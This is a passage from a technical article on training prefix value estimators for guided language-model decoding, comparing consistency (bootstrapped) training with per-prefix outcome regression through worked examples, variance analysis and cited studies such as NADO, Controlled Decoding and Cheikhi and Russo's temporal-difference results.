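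With full-expectation targets, the true values have zero residual with or without a stop-gradient, and Zhao and colleagues restate the CD-Q loss without one. The stop-gradient still affects training before the loss reaches its minimum. In round 1 of the table above, the predictions for the finished texts are correct and the entry after A is still 0.5. Without a stop-gradient, the error after A would pull the predictions for AA and AB upwards, away from labels they already match. Nikulkov saw similar damage with a related loss that pulls every intermediate score toward the network's own final score. When gradients could flow into the final score, that score's accuracy fell faster as the weight on the loss increased.

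Zhu and colleagues write their loss as a squared sampled difference with no stop-gradient. Minimising it exactly as written would flatten the predictions, but an implementation may hold the target constant even though the formula doesn't show this.

A stop-gradient fixes the target for only one update, because the next update computes a new target from the changed weights. A prefix and its extensions are nearly identical texts, so an update that raises or lowers the prediction for the prefix usually moves the predictions for its extensions, and therefore the target, in the same direction.

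Deep reinforcement learning commonly handles this with a delayed target network, an older copy of the estimator that computes all the targets and stays frozen for many updates before it receives the current weights. This requires memory for a second network and an extra forward pass. Label information also reaches earlier prefixes more slowly, because the targets improve only at each refresh. Mudgal and colleagues define CD-Q with targets from the current network. They mention the many later refinements of deep Q-learning as possible improvements but did not try them. Maystre and colleagues write their loss with separate reference weights. In their theoretical version, the network trains to convergence against the old weights, which are then replaced, but in practice they used ordinary stochastic gradient updates.

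### The same condition in logarithms

Guided decoding is sensitive to relative errors, but squared error measures absolute ones. It treats a prediction of 0.51 for a true 0.50 the same as a prediction of 0.02 for a true 0.01, though the second would double a token's weight. Taking logarithms of both sides of the identity puts errors on a relative scale:

$$\ln V(s) = \ln \sum_y p(y \mid s)\,V(sy).$$

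Zhao and colleagues use a squared loss on this equation as one of their baselines:

$$\sum_{t<T}\Big(\ln \sum_y p(y \mid s_t)\,\mathrm{sg}[\hat V(s_t y)] - \ln \hat V(s_t)\Big)^2 + \big(\ln \phi - \ln \hat V(s_T)\big)^2.$$

Here $\phi$ is a positive score for the finished text and replaces the label. An error of 0.01 adds about 0.0004 to this loss when the value is 0.50, and 0.48 when the value is 0.01.

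The formula has two origins. One is soft Q-learning. If the finished text has a reward $r$, set $\phi = e^{\beta r}$ for some constant $\beta$, and write each value as $e^{\beta Q}$. The identity becomes

$$Q(s) = \frac1\beta \ln \sum_y p(y \mid s)\,e^{\beta Q(sy)},$$

which is a soft Bellman equation. For small $\beta$, the right side is close to the average of $Q$ over the extensions. As $\beta$ grows, it approaches the $Q$ of the best extension the base model could write, so it is a softened maximum.

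The other origin is twisted sequential Monte Carlo, the sampling method that Zhao and colleagues study. It grows many partial texts in parallel, and at intervals it duplicates those with high weights and drops those with low ones. If each token comes from the base model's distribution reweighted by estimated values, a text's weight at each step is

$$w = \frac{\sum_y p(y \mid s)\,\hat V(sy)}{\hat V(s)}.$$

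With exact values, this is the sum of the reweighted probabilities, so it equals 1. The loss for unfinished prefixes is the square of $\ln w$, so it penalises exactly the errors that make the weights uneven.

This loss can't be used directly with a strict pass-or-fail test, because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. Failing texts need a small positive score $\epsilon$, which changes the value of a prefix from $V$ to $V + \epsilon(1-V)$. The change is negligible if $\epsilon$ is much smaller than the values of interest, but a smaller $\epsilon$ also puts more weight on failures in the loss. If $\epsilon$ is 0.0001, predicting 0.01 for a text that failed gives a loss of about 21, even though for most purposes both numbers mean that the text will not pass.

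The sum over next tokens also has to stay inside the logarithm. With the plain loss, a single sampled token was an unbiased substitute for the sum. Here, the sampled target would be $\ln \hat V(sy)$, and the squared loss would fit its average. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a logarithm is never greater than the logarithm of the average:

$$\sum_y p(y \mid s) \ln V(sy) \;\le\; \ln \sum_y p(y \mid s)\,V(sy),$$

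with equality only if every possible next token has the same value. The network would learn the geometric mean of the extensions' values when it should learn the arithmetic mean. At the tree's prompt, the geometric mean is $0.1^{0.7} \times 0.6^{0.3} \approx 0.17$, and the true value is 0.25.

More data does not remove the bias, which compounds from step to step. If failing texts score 0.001 and both steps in the tree use sampled logarithmic targets, the prediction at the prompt falls to $0.001^{0.75}$, or about 0.006. Regressing every prefix on the logarithm of its observed final score gives the same prediction. Zhao and colleagues attribute this loss to Deng and Raffel.

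Path-consistency losses escape this bias by training the guided sampler at the same time. Let $q(y \mid s)$ be the guided sampler's probability for a token. For exact values and the ideal sampler, $q(y \mid s)/p(y \mid s) = V(sy)/V(s)$, so

$$\ln V(sy) - \ln V(s) - \ln \frac{q(y \mid s)}{p(y \mid s)} = 0$$

for each token separately, and not just on average. A single observed token is therefore enough to test the equation. In the tree, an opening B has a value ratio of 0.6 to 0.25 and a probability ratio of 0.72 to 0.3, and both are 2.4. The equations can also be added up over several tokens, in which case the intermediate values cancel. The drawback is that the values and the sampler both have to be learned, and an error in one shows up as an error in the other.

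### Three different quantities

Papers on guided decoding use "value" for at least three things, which lead to different choices of token.

| Quantity | Definition at a prefix | Weight it gives a candidate token |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance probability | $V = \mathbb{E}[L]$ | $V$ |
| Soft value | $\frac1\beta \ln \mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r}]$ | $\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r}]$ |
| Expected reward in Controlled Decoding | $\mathbb{E}[r]$ | $e^{\lambda \mathbb{E}[r]}$ |

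All expectations are over the base model's completions. The $\lambda$ in the last row is the strength of steering in Mudgal and colleagues' sampler. At 0 the text comes from the unmodified base model, and larger values shift sampling further toward high-reward tokens. This $\lambda$ is unrelated to the λ that mixes predictions and outcomes in training targets.

The last two rows differ in whether the exponential comes before or after averaging, and this can reverse a preference. Mudgal and colleagues used the logarithm of a classifier's probability as the reward in their experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness. Suppose one token leads to responses that the classifier rates at 0.9 or 0.1 with equal chance, and another leads only to responses rated 0.4. The average ratings are 0.5 and 0.4, so the first token is better if we read a rating as the chance of acceptance. The soft value with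 $\beta = 1$ also ranks the first token higher. The expected log ratings are about −1.20 and −0.92, and exponentiating them with $\lambda = 1$ gives weights of 0.3 and 0.4, which favor the second token.

Mudgal and colleagues' rule is optimal for the problem they pose, which treats each token separately. That problem trades off the gain in expected reward, assuming the unmodified base model writes everything afterwards, against how far the token's distribution departs from the base model's. In practice the sampler also steers later tokens. The soft value accounts for this because it solves the corresponding problem for the whole response.

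When the reward is a 0-or-1 label, the expected reward is $V$, but the weight $e^{\lambda V}$ differs from $V$. In the tree, the values after B and A are 0.6 and 0.1, a ratio of 6, and $\lambda \approx 3.6$ reproduces that ratio for the first token. For the second token, the values are 1 and 0. The same $\lambda$ multiplies the passing token's odds against the failing one by only 36, whereas exact conditioning would rule out the failing token. A model trained with CD-Q can still be used to sample accepted text in its natural proportions if tokens are weighted by $V$ itself.

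### Mixing predictions with the outcome

Between the next prediction (λ = 0) and the observed outcome (λ = 1), Maystre and colleagues use a target that looks ahead by every possible distance at once:

$$z_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{k-1}\,\hat V(s_{t+k}) + \lambda^{T-t} L, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

Each additional token of distance multiplies a prediction's weight by λ, and the label gets the remaining weight, so the weights always add up to 1. For a five-token text, the target at the bare prompt has the following weights.

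| Component | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction after 1 token | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Prediction after 2 tokens | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Prediction after 3 tokens | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Prediction after 4 tokens | 0 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| Prediction for the finished text | 0 | 0.03125 | 0 |
| Label | 0 | 0.03125 | 1 |

If the five predictions are 0.4, 0.5, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 and the text passes, the target is 0.4 at λ = 0, about 0.46 at λ = 0.5, and 1 at λ = 1. The label has more weight later in the text. After three tokens with λ = 0.5, for example, the weights are 0.5 for the next prediction, 0.25 for the prediction for the finished text and 0.25 for the label.

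Nobody needs to compute the sum term by term. Starting from $z_T = L$ and working backwards,

$$z_t = (1-\lambda)\,\hat V(s_{t+1}) + \lambda z_{t+1},$$

so one pass over the predictions yields every target. Maystre and colleagues combine these targets with cross-entropy, because they regard Mudgal and colleagues' squared error as a poor fit for binary outcomes. All the predictions in a λ-target come from the text that actually followed, so it is a sampled target, with the noise that entails.

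The label's weight shrinks exponentially with the number of tokens left in the text. At λ = 0.95, its weight at the start of a 1,000-token response is $0.95^{1000}$, or about $5 \times 10^{-23}$. The weight exceeds 1 percent only within the last 89 tokens, and half only within the last 13. On average, the predictions in the target lie about 20 tokens ahead. To give the label half the weight at the start of such a response, λ would have to be about 0.9993.

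Nikulkov, for example, used λ = 0.95 on responses of up to 1,024 tokens when training a version of Maystre and colleagues' method for comparison. The outcome still influences such a network's early predictions, but it reaches them through a chain of intermediate predictions, each trained toward those slightly later in the text. A sensible λ therefore depends on the length of the text, and a value that worked on short documents may result in almost pure bootstrapping on long chains of reasoning.

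### Outcome regression with a consistency penalty

λ-targets combine the two methods inside the target. Meng and colleagues combine them in the loss. Their estimator, NADO (for "NeurAlly-Decomposed Oracle"), trains every prefix on the observed label with cross-entropy, as in per-prefix regression, and adds a penalty for each prefix that disagrees with its extensions:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_t \mathrm{CE}\big(L, \hat V(s_t)\big) + c \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\Big(\sum_y p(y \mid s_t)\hat V(s_t y)\,\Big\|\,\hat V(s_t)\Big).$$

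The Kullback–Leibler divergence here compares two coin flips with the given probabilities of success, and is zero only if the probabilities are equal. The constant $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. (Meng and colleagues call it λ, a third use of the letter.) The network from the previous section predicted 0.4 after both A and B but 0.25 at the prompt, so the penalty at the prompt is $0.4 \ln(0.4/0.25) + 0.6 \ln(0.6/0.75)$, or about 0.054.

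This design avoids several of the difficulties above. The estimator is trained on a label at every prefix, so label information doesn't have to propagate back from later prefixes, and a constant prediction is no longer a solution. The penalty uses the full average over next tokens, so it has no variance term that would flatten the predictions. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the true values minimize the cross-entropy and make the penalty zero, so the two terms don't conflict for any value of $c$. They conflict only when the data or the network is limited, and $c$ then sets how much fit to the observed labels is given up for agreement between a prefix and its extensions.

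Meng and colleagues justify the penalty with two bounds on how far the guided text distribution departs from the ideal one. If every estimate is within a factor $\delta$ of the true value, the divergence from the ideal distribution to the guided one is less than $(2n+2)\ln\delta$ for responses of $n$ tokens. If the estimates also satisfy the identity exactly, the divergence is less than $2\ln\delta$ at any length. For 100-token responses and errors of up to 10 percent ($\delta = 1.1$), the bounds are about 19 and 0.19.

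The second bound follows from the cancellation that makes guided decoding work. When the identity holds, only the errors at the prompt and at the finished text remain, and each contributes at most $\ln\delta$. When it fails, the sampler has to rescale the reweighted probabilities at every step, and each rescaling can add error. These are worst-case bounds, so an inconsistent estimator can do much better than its bound.

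They tested the penalty on CommonGen, a task in which the model must write a sentence containing a given set of words. The base model was a fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, and the training data included 32 sampled sentences for each set of words. Without the penalty, the estimator overfitted as training went on. The guided model still included the required words, but the quality of its sentences fell. With the penalty, quality fell much less over additional passes through the data.

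If some consistency helps, one might build an estimator that is consistent by construction. This was tried by Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *DiNADO*, a follow-up that shares two authors with the original and identifies the penalty's condition as a Bellman equation. In the strict variant, DiNADO-Hard, the network outputs only relative scores $\rho(y \mid s)$ for the next tokens, and the values follow from

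$$\hat V(sy) = \hat V(s)\,\frac{\rho(y \mid s)}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid s)\,\rho(y' \mid s)}.$$

Averaging both sides over the base model's next tokens gives $\hat V(s)$, whatever the scores are, so no penalty is needed. A second variant, DiNADO-Soft, also separates relative scores from their overall scale, but it learns the scale freely at each step and keeps the penalty.

On CommonGen, with an estimator the size of GPT-2 Base, both variants included 97.9 percent of the required words on the test set. The strict variant scored 29.0 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with reference sentences, while the soft one scored 31.4 and the original NADO 30.7. Lu and colleagues conclude that exact consistency interfered with learning from the labels.

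They trace part of the trouble to the prompt. In the strict variant, the prompt's estimate sets the scale for every value after it. If a network had all the relative scores in the tree right but put the prompt at 0.5 instead of 0.25, its value after B would be $0.5 \times 2.4 = 1.2$, which is not a probability. This would not affect the sampler, which uses only ratios, but the cross-entropy loss would be undefined at that prefix. To fix that, the network would have to change either the prompt's estimate or relative scores that were already correct.

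## When consistency reduces noise and saves data

An outcome label is noisy because it depends on everything the base model has yet to write. A sampled target depends only on the next token, provided the prediction at the next prefix is accurate. The law of total variance gives the size of each part:

$$V(s)\big(1-V(s)\big) = \mathrm{Var}_y\big[V(sy)\big] + \mathbb{E}_y\big[V(sy)(1-V(sy))\big].$$

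The left side is the variance of the label. The first term on the right is the variance of the next prefix's value, and the second is the average variance that remains once the next token is known. At the tree's prompt, the label's variance of 0.1875 splits into 0.0525 and $0.7 \times 0.09 + 0.3 \times 0.24 = 0.135$.

We can split the second term the same way at the next token, and so on to the end of the text. The label's variance is therefore the sum of the expected contributions of all the remaining tokens. That sum can't exceed 0.25, so in responses of 1,000 tokens the average contribution is at most 0.00025, which means the value typically changes by at most about 0.016 per token.

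Suppose a prefix has value 0.5, and the next token raises or lowers it by 0.05 with equal chance. An accurate sampled target is then 0.55 or 0.45, with a variance of 0.0025. The label has a variance of 0.25, a hundred times as much. Estimating the value with a standard error of 0.01 would take 2,500 labels but only 25 of these targets.

This comparison assumes that the next values are already accurate, but the estimator has to learn them from labels too. Suppose 100 training texts start with the prefix and about 50 continue to each of the two extensions. If those texts are the only source of information, each extension's estimate has a variance of $0.2475/50$, or about 0.005. The average of the two estimates has a variance of 0.002475, and the random choice of token adds $0.0025/100 = 0.000025$. The total is 0.0025, exactly the variance of an average of 100 labels. The targets vary less than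 the labels, but they include the errors in the predictions used to compute them.

If each extension's estimate were based on 5,000 texts instead of 50, the total would be about 0.00005, fifty times smaller. Nearly all of those texts would have to reach the extension without passing through the original prefix.

### Paths that meet

Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, worked out how much such additional data helps. They study a finite-state Markov chain, a random process whose future depends only on its current state. Both methods learn from the same independent runs and keep a table with one entry per state. The Monte Carlo entry is the average outcome of the runs that visited the state. The temporal-difference entries solve the one-step identity, with observed transition frequencies in place of the true probabilities.

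For a chain that never returns to a state, write $q(u)$ for the probability that a run visits state $u$, and $q(u \mid s)$ for that probability among runs that visit $s$. Let $\sigma^2(u)$ be the variance that the next move from $u$ contributes. With a large number $n$ of runs, the two mean squared errors are approximately

$$\text{Monte Carlo: } \frac1n \sum_u \frac{q(u \mid s)\,\sigma^2(u)}{q(s)}, \qquad \text{temporal difference: } \frac1n \sum_u \frac{q(u \mid s)^2\,\sigma^2(u)}{q(u)}.$$

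The sums run over $s$ and all states that can follow it. Monte Carlo learns about each later state only from runs that passed through $s$, while temporal-difference learning uses every run that reached that state. The ratio of the second expression's term for $u$ to the first's is $q(s)\,q(u \mid s)/q(u)$, the fraction of runs reaching $u$ that passed through $s$.

Cheikhi and Russo prove that the ratio of the two squared errors tends to a weighted average of these fractions. They call this average the inverse trajectory pooling coefficient. A later state gets more weight if runs from $s$ often reach it and its next move contributes a lot of variance. A small coefficient means that most of the useful data about what follows $s$ comes from runs that didn't pass through $s$. The coefficient is never above 1, so in this setting temporal-difference learning is at least as accurate in the limit.

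Their introductory example is an online shop testing 100 designs for a product page. Each visitor sees one design at random and either leaves or clicks through to a shared checkout page. Only a small fraction of those who reach it buy. Monte Carlo estimates a design's value as the fraction of its own visitors who bought. Temporal-difference learning multiplies the design's click rate by the purchase rate among everyone who reached the checkout.

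Suppose each design has 1,000 visitors, a tenth of them click, and a tenth of those who click buy, so every design has a true value of 0.01. The Monte Carlo estimate uses about ten purchases and has a standard error of about 0.0031. The temporal-difference estimate has a standard error of about 0.0010, so its squared error is one tenth as large. Each design supplies only one percent of the checkout data, but the reduction is less than a hundredfold because the click rate must still be estimated from the design's own visitors.

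Maystre and colleagues adapted another of Cheikhi and Russo's examples to pass-or-fail outcomes. Their chain has several layers of $W$ states each. Every state leads to each state in the next layer with equal probability, and each state in the last layer leads to either outcome with probability one half. For a state in the first layer, the squared error of temporal-difference learning tends to $1/W$ of the Monte Carlo error. The example is especially favourable to temporal-difference learning because every state has a value of 0.5, so all the variance comes from the final step, and only one in $W$ of the runs reaching any last-layer state began at the first-layer state being estimated.

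Cheikhi and Russo's layered chain had random transition probabilities and a noisy reward at every step. With five states per layer, a horizon of 120 steps and 2,000 runs, the squared error of temporal-difference learning was about one fifth that of Monte Carlo.

In tests on chains where runs from different starting states follow separate paths before meeting, the gain was smaller the later the paths met. When the paths met only at the end, the two methods gave identical estimates.

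The formulas describe a table trained until it stops changing. Grünewälder and Obermayer (2009), in *The Optimal Unbiased Value Estimator*, simulated random chains with ten layers of 20 states. Solving the identity exactly was far more accurate than Monte Carlo, even with few runs. Ordinary temporal-difference learning, which made one small update per observed move, was only about as accurate as Monte Carlo. A single pass through the data may therefore not extract the additional information available when paths meet.

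### Differences and ratios

The gain can be much larger when estimating the difference between two values. In the layered chain, temporal-difference learning estimated the difference between the values of two starting states with up to 100 times less squared error. Runs from both states soon reach the same later states, so both value estimates depend on the estimates for those later states, and errors in these shared estimates largely cancel in the difference.

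The theorem behind this uses a "crossing time", which is shorter than the full run and is roughly how long runs from the two states take to reach a common state. With temporal-difference learning, the error in the estimated difference between the two states' values grows at most in proportion to the crossing time. With Monte Carlo, it grows with the full length of the run if every step adds a minimum amount of noise. A prefix value estimator doesn't meet this condition, because the label's variance can't exceed 0.25 however long the text is.

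The cancellation doesn't depend on that condition, and it would be useful in guided decoding, which compares the values of alternative next tokens. In the shop example, the temporal-difference estimates for two designs use the same estimated purchase rate, so their ratio equals the ratio of the click rates, however inaccurate the purchase rate estimate is. With Monte Carlo, the comparison would rest on two separate counts of about ten purchases each.

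### Prefixes never meet

These gains require different paths to reach the same state. If a state is the full text so far, only one path leads to it, because every text that starts with a given prefix has passed through all of that prefix's shorter prefixes. When $u$ extends $s$, the fraction of texts reaching $u$ that came through $s$ is therefore always 1, and so is the pooling coefficient. Cheikhi and Russo's theorem then predicts no gain.

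With sampled targets, the two methods give identical estimates, not just equally accurate ones, for any finite set of texts. To see this, let $n(s)$ be the number of training texts that pass through $s$, and $k(s)$ the number of those that pass the test. Per-prefix regression sets the table entry for $s$ to the average label, $k(s)/n(s)$.

Consistency training sets it to the average entry over the next prefixes in the data:

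$$\hat V(s) = \sum_y \frac{n(sy)}{n(s)}\,\hat V(sy).$$

Start at the finished texts, where both methods store the label. Now suppose the two methods agree on every extension of $s$, so that $\hat V(sy) = k(sy)/n(sy)$. Substituting this cancels $n(sy)$:

$$\hat V(s) = \sum_y \frac{n(sy)}{n(s)} \cdot \frac{k(sy)}{n(sy)} = \frac{\sum_y k(sy)}{n(s)} = \frac{k(s)}{n(s)}.$$

The last step holds because each text passing through $s$ continues to exactly one extension of $s$. The two methods therefore agree at every prefix, by induction backward from the finished texts.

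The cancellation fails in the shop because about 100 visitors go from a given design to the checkout, but the estimate at the checkout is an average over about 10,000 visitors. In a prefix tree, by contrast, the number of texts that move from $s$ to $sy$ equals the number that visit $sy$.

Suppose, for example, that the ten responses from the introductory section are seven copies of AA and one each of AB, BA and BB, and that only responses ending in B pass.

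| Prefix | Texts through it | Accepted | Average label | Average entry at the next prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 0.125 | 7/8 × 0 + 1/8 × 1 = 0.125 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1 = 0.5 |
| Bare prompt | 10 | 2 | 0.2 | 8/10 × 0.125 + 2/10 × 0.5 = 0.2 |

If every text has equal weight and training runs to convergence, targets with any λ between 0 and 1 lead to the same table, because averaging the entries two or more tokens ahead also gives $k(s)/n(s)$. λ then affects only how training reaches that table.

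The general condition, which Grünewälder and Obermayer call the Full Information Criterion, is that every run that reaches a successor of $s$ must have visited $s$ first. When it holds and rewards aren't discounted, Monte Carlo and the solution of the empirical identity give the same estimate, a result they credit to a 1996 theorem by Singh and Sutton. They also show that this estimate has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimate when the transition probabilities are unknown, so combining the same labels differently can't improve on their average without accepting bias or using outside information.

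Cheikhi and Russo note that if the shop recorded which design had brought each visitor to the checkout, it would have 100 separate checkout states and the advantage would vanish. Maystre and colleagues point out that any sequence satisfies the Markov condition if each state contains the whole prefix, but with those states the error ratio in their layered example would be 1 instead of $1/W$. They acknowledge that the theory for tables doesn't strictly apply to the language models they train, and offer it as intuition. For that intuition to hold, something must let different prefixes share information.

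### Averaging outcomes over a prefix tree

Some training methods build this table explicitly. In *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs*, Tran, Yao and Yu (2025) sample a group of responses to one question and merge their shared beginnings into a tree. Without training a network to predict it, they compute the value of a prefix as the average outcome of the sampled responses that start with it, which is exactly $k(s)/n(s)$.

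Tran and colleagues use these values to decide which tokens to reinforce when training a language model. Their baseline, GRPO, gives every token in a response the same credit, based on how the response scored relative to its group. They add to this credit the change in estimated value from one prefix to the next. They call this a temporal-difference correction, but the values are plain averages of outcomes, so they are no less noisy than values from tabular regression.

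The estimates are rough because the main experiments sampled only six responses per question. An average of six labels has a standard error of about 0.2 when the value is 0.5. Once a response has separated from all the others, its estimate is its own label for every remaining token. The estimated value therefore changes only where sampled responses diverge. *SIPO* (2026) reports that in 512 trees of sampled agent responses, 81.8 percent of the internal nodes had only one child, so the value passed through them unchanged.

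Even so, training improved. Qwen3-4B reached 91.0 percent on the MATH benchmark with the added term, compared with 87.6 percent with GRPO. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B gained roughly half a point to two points with groups of three, five, seven and nine responses. These scores measure the trained language model's performance, not how close the estimates were to the true values. Performance also improved faster on questions whose trees started with more branches, but those questions may have differed in other ways, such as difficulty.

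When responses deliberately branch from a shared beginning to save computation, they also stop being independent samples for the prompt. For $N$ responses in equal groups of $m$, each group sharing a prefix, *SIPO*'s variance formula gives an effective number of independent responses of

$$\frac{N}{1+\rho(m-1)},$$

where $\rho$ is the part of the outcome variance that comes from differences between groups. In the variance split at the start of this section, $\rho$ is the variance of the value at the branching point divided by $V(1-V)$. Take 16 responses in four groups of four, from a prompt of value 0.5. If the value at the branching point is 0.55 or 0.45, $\rho$ is 0.01 and the 16 responses are worth about 15.5 independent ones. If it is 0.9 or 0.1, $\rho$ is 0.64 and they are worth about 5.5. Sharing a beginning costs little until the text reaches a decisive choice.

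### Using the known token probabilities

The equivalence depends on weighting each next token by how often it occurred in the sample. For a language model, those frequencies add unnecessary error, because the model provides the exact probabilities. The full-expectation target uses the exact probabilities instead.

Suppose a prefix has two equally likely next tokens, with values 0.9 and 0.1, so its own value is 0.5. The average of 100 labels has a variance of $0.25/100 = 0.0025$. Some of that variance arises because the sample might contain, say, 58 continuations with the good token and 42 with the bad one. With the known probabilities, each token's average counts for exactly half, whatever the split. Each average rests on about 50 labels and has a variance of about $0.09/50 = 0.0018$, so the combined estimate has a variance of

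$$0.5^2 \times 0.0018 + 0.5^2 \times 0.0018 = 0.0009.$$

The standard error falls from 0.05 to 0.03. Reaching that with plain averaging would take about 280 labels instead of 100.

Known probabilities remove the first term of the variance split, which here is 0.16 out of 0.25. In the earlier case, where the next token moved the value by only 0.05, that term was 0.0025, so known probabilities would reduce the variance of 100 labels by only one percent. They help most when one token changes the value a lot, and least when an accurate sampled target already has little noise.

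We can also use the known probabilities to correct every later token. In the ten-response example, correcting only the first token raised the prompt's estimate from 0.2 to about 0.24. If we also correct the second token, the estimates after A, after B and at the prompt become exactly 0.1, 0.6 and 0.25. No sampling error remains, because all four possible responses occur in the sample and their labels are certain.

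*Reducing Sampling Error in Batch Temporal Difference Learning* (Pavse, Durugkar and colleagues, 2020) applies the same correction to reinforcement learning. The correction weights each observed action by its true probability divided by its frequency in the data. In a small grid world where each action has only one possible result, as adding a token to a prefix does, the correction's advantage over ordinary temporal-difference learning grew sharply with more data. By ten episodes the data contained every possible move, and the correction removed all the error from sampled actions.

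On two pole-balancing tasks with neural networks, the gains were smaller but often statistically significant. They tended to be larger when the value network was more expressive. The two methods converged with large datasets, as observed frequencies approached the true probabilities.

Consistency can remove all the error only if every possible action from each state occurs at least once in the data. The grid world met this condition, but long texts rarely do, because most long prefixes occur only once. At such a prefix, a table has a value for only one next token. Rescaling the known probabilities to cover only that token gives it a weight of 1, which produces the sampled target again. Giving the missing tokens a value of zero would be worse, because it would make the estimate too low. A table can therefore benefit from consistency mainly near the prompt, where many texts share each prefix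 and a few likely tokens account for most of the probability.

Per-prefix regression could also achieve this gain, without bootstrapping, by weighting the responses. A had a probability of 0.7 but started eight of the ten responses, so each response starting with A should have a weight of 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. Each one starting with B should have a weight of 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. The weighted average of the labels is then $(0.875 + 1.5)/10 = 0.2375$, the same as from the one-step identity with the first token corrected. The full-expectation target adds a convenient way to combine the known probabilities with a network's predictions for tokens that the data doesn't contain.

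### Sharing through a network

Unlike a prefix table, a neural network can also treat two different texts as the same situation. Suppose 100 solutions to a problem start with different sentences but all arrive at the same quadratic equation. If the network gives similar predictions whenever that equation remains to be solved, the outcomes of all 100 solutions help it estimate the chance of acceptance from that point. Consistency training can then pass that estimate back to each opening, as it did from the checkout to the page designs.

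Per-prefix regression also shares information through the network, but it links an opening only to the outcomes of texts that begin the same way or in a way the network represents similarly. Consistency training can also link openings that look nothing alike if their continuations come to look alike. This is the main reason to expect it to save data on text, and it depends on which prefixes the network represents similarly. If some of the openings contain a mistake that makes the equation wrong, sharing the equation's value among all of them introduces bias.

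Some systems choose the merges by hand. *WEIR* (2026) trains agents that write out their reasoning between actions, and puts histories with the same actions into one tree node even if the reasoning differs. For web and household tasks, the actions must match exactly after normalisation. For search tasks, it merges queries under the same parent node if they are similar enough. This pools more outcomes at each node and removes variation due to wording, but assumes that the wording doesn't matter. If the reasoning stays in the agent's context and affects its later actions, the merged value is an average over different situations.

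Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested merging on mathematical solutions in *Hista and Numca*. Their method, Numca, represents a partial solution by the set of numbers it has produced so far, and estimates its chance of success by averaging the outcomes of all sampled solutions that reached the same set. They tested it on about 5,000 partial solutions to roughly 1,000 problems, with 40 sampled solutions per problem, and compared each estimate with the success rate of 20 new continuations. The average absolute error was 0.136 for Numca and 0.164 for a baseline that gave every partial solution the average outcome for its problem.

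Those errors include noise in the reference values, since an average of 20 labels has a standard error of 0.11 at a value of 0.5. The true relative improvement is therefore probably larger than the measured one. The improvement didn't carry over to multiple-choice science questions, where intermediate numbers are rare. Numca's error on those questions was 0.217, compared with 0.215 for the problem average.

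Numca pools outcomes directly and doesn't bootstrap. Chen and colleagues also trained value networks on the mathematical solutions, and bootstrapping (λ = 0.95) did slightly worse than using full outcomes (λ = 1). The errors were 0.169 and 0.161 on solutions the networks hadn't seen, and 0.158 and 0.152 on those they had trained on. The predictions stayed close to the average for each problem, so the networks had learned how hard a problem was but little about how well a particular solution was going. In effect, they had pooled too much by treating nearly all prefixes of a problem alike.

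*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) reports a similar effect, which it calls "value flattening", in mathematical reasoning and in a small artificial environment, where it worsened as the number of states grew. According to the paper, flattening occurs because all prefixes of a response share one target, which penalises differences between their predictions, and because updates from neighbouring prefixes are largely redundant. It proposes training on fewer positions per response, which reduces the redundancy without bootstrapping.

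Chen and colleagues' results come from one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the differences between settings of λ are small. Still, the results show that a network doesn't automatically find the useful similarities between prefixes, even when its targets rely on its own later predictions. Maystre and colleagues, by contrast, measured accuracy gains from consistency training on real text. *Le Critique* (2026) trains its value networks with λ = 1 throughout, accepting the noise of full outcomes on the grounds that relying on the network's own predictions introduces bias.

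## How errors in bootstrapped targets accumulate

Consistency training replaces a noisy outcome with a prediction, so any error in that prediction becomes part of the targets for earlier prefixes. The harm depends on whether the errors cancel or add up as they pass from later prefixes to earlier ones.

Write $e(s) = \hat V(s) - V(s)$ for the error at a prefix, and $f(s)$ for its fitting error, the amount by which the prediction misses its own target:

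$$f(s) = \hat V(s) - \sum_y p(y \mid s)\,\hat V(sy).$$

The true values satisfy $V(s) = \sum_y p(y \mid s)\,V(sy)$. Subtracting this from the line above and rearranging gives

$$e(s) = f(s) + \sum_y p(y \mid s)\,e(sy).$$

The error at a prefix is its own fitting error plus the expected error at its extensions. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, derive the same relation for reinforcement learning in general, with a discount on later errors. Text has no discount, so nothing fades. Applying the relation again at each extension, until every text is finished, gives

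$$e(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(s_t) + f(s_{t+1}) + \dots + f(s_{T-1}) + e(s_T) \mid s_t\big],$$

where $e(s_T)$ is the error on the finished text. In per-prefix regression, the expected target is $V(s)$ itself, so the error at a prefix is only its own fitting error.

### A small error repeated 500 times

Suppose a prompt has a true value of 0.5 and its responses are 500 tokens long. The network predicts finished texts perfectly, but at every unfinished prefix its prediction is 0.0005 above its target. The error is 0.0005 one token before the end, 0.001 two tokens before the end, and $500 \times 0.0005 = 0.25$ at the prompt, so the network predicts 0.75 there instead of 0.5.

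An error of 0.0005 per token could easily go unnoticed during training. If the label's variance of 0.25 is spread evenly over 500 tokens, each sampled target has a variance of 0.0005, or a standard deviation of about 0.022. It takes 2,000 such targets to bring the standard error down to 0.0005, the size of the error itself. The accumulated error is much easier to detect. With only 100 finished responses to the prompt, the average label has a standard error of 0.05, so a prediction of 0.75 is five standard errors above the true value of 0.5.

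If the fitting errors alternate between +0.0005 and −0.0005, they cancel in pairs and the error at the prompt is zero. If their signs are random, 500 of them along one response add up to about $0.0005 \times \sqrt{500}$, or 0.011, and averaging over many continuations usually shrinks the total further. So a network with larger errors of mixed sign can be far more accurate at the prompt than one with tiny errors that all have the same sign.

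Neighbouring prefixes are nearly the same text and pass through the same weights, so when one prediction is above its target, the next is likely to be too. The sampled logarithmic targets described earlier are an extreme case, because Jensen's inequality makes every one of them too low on average.

### Fewer links between the prompt and the label

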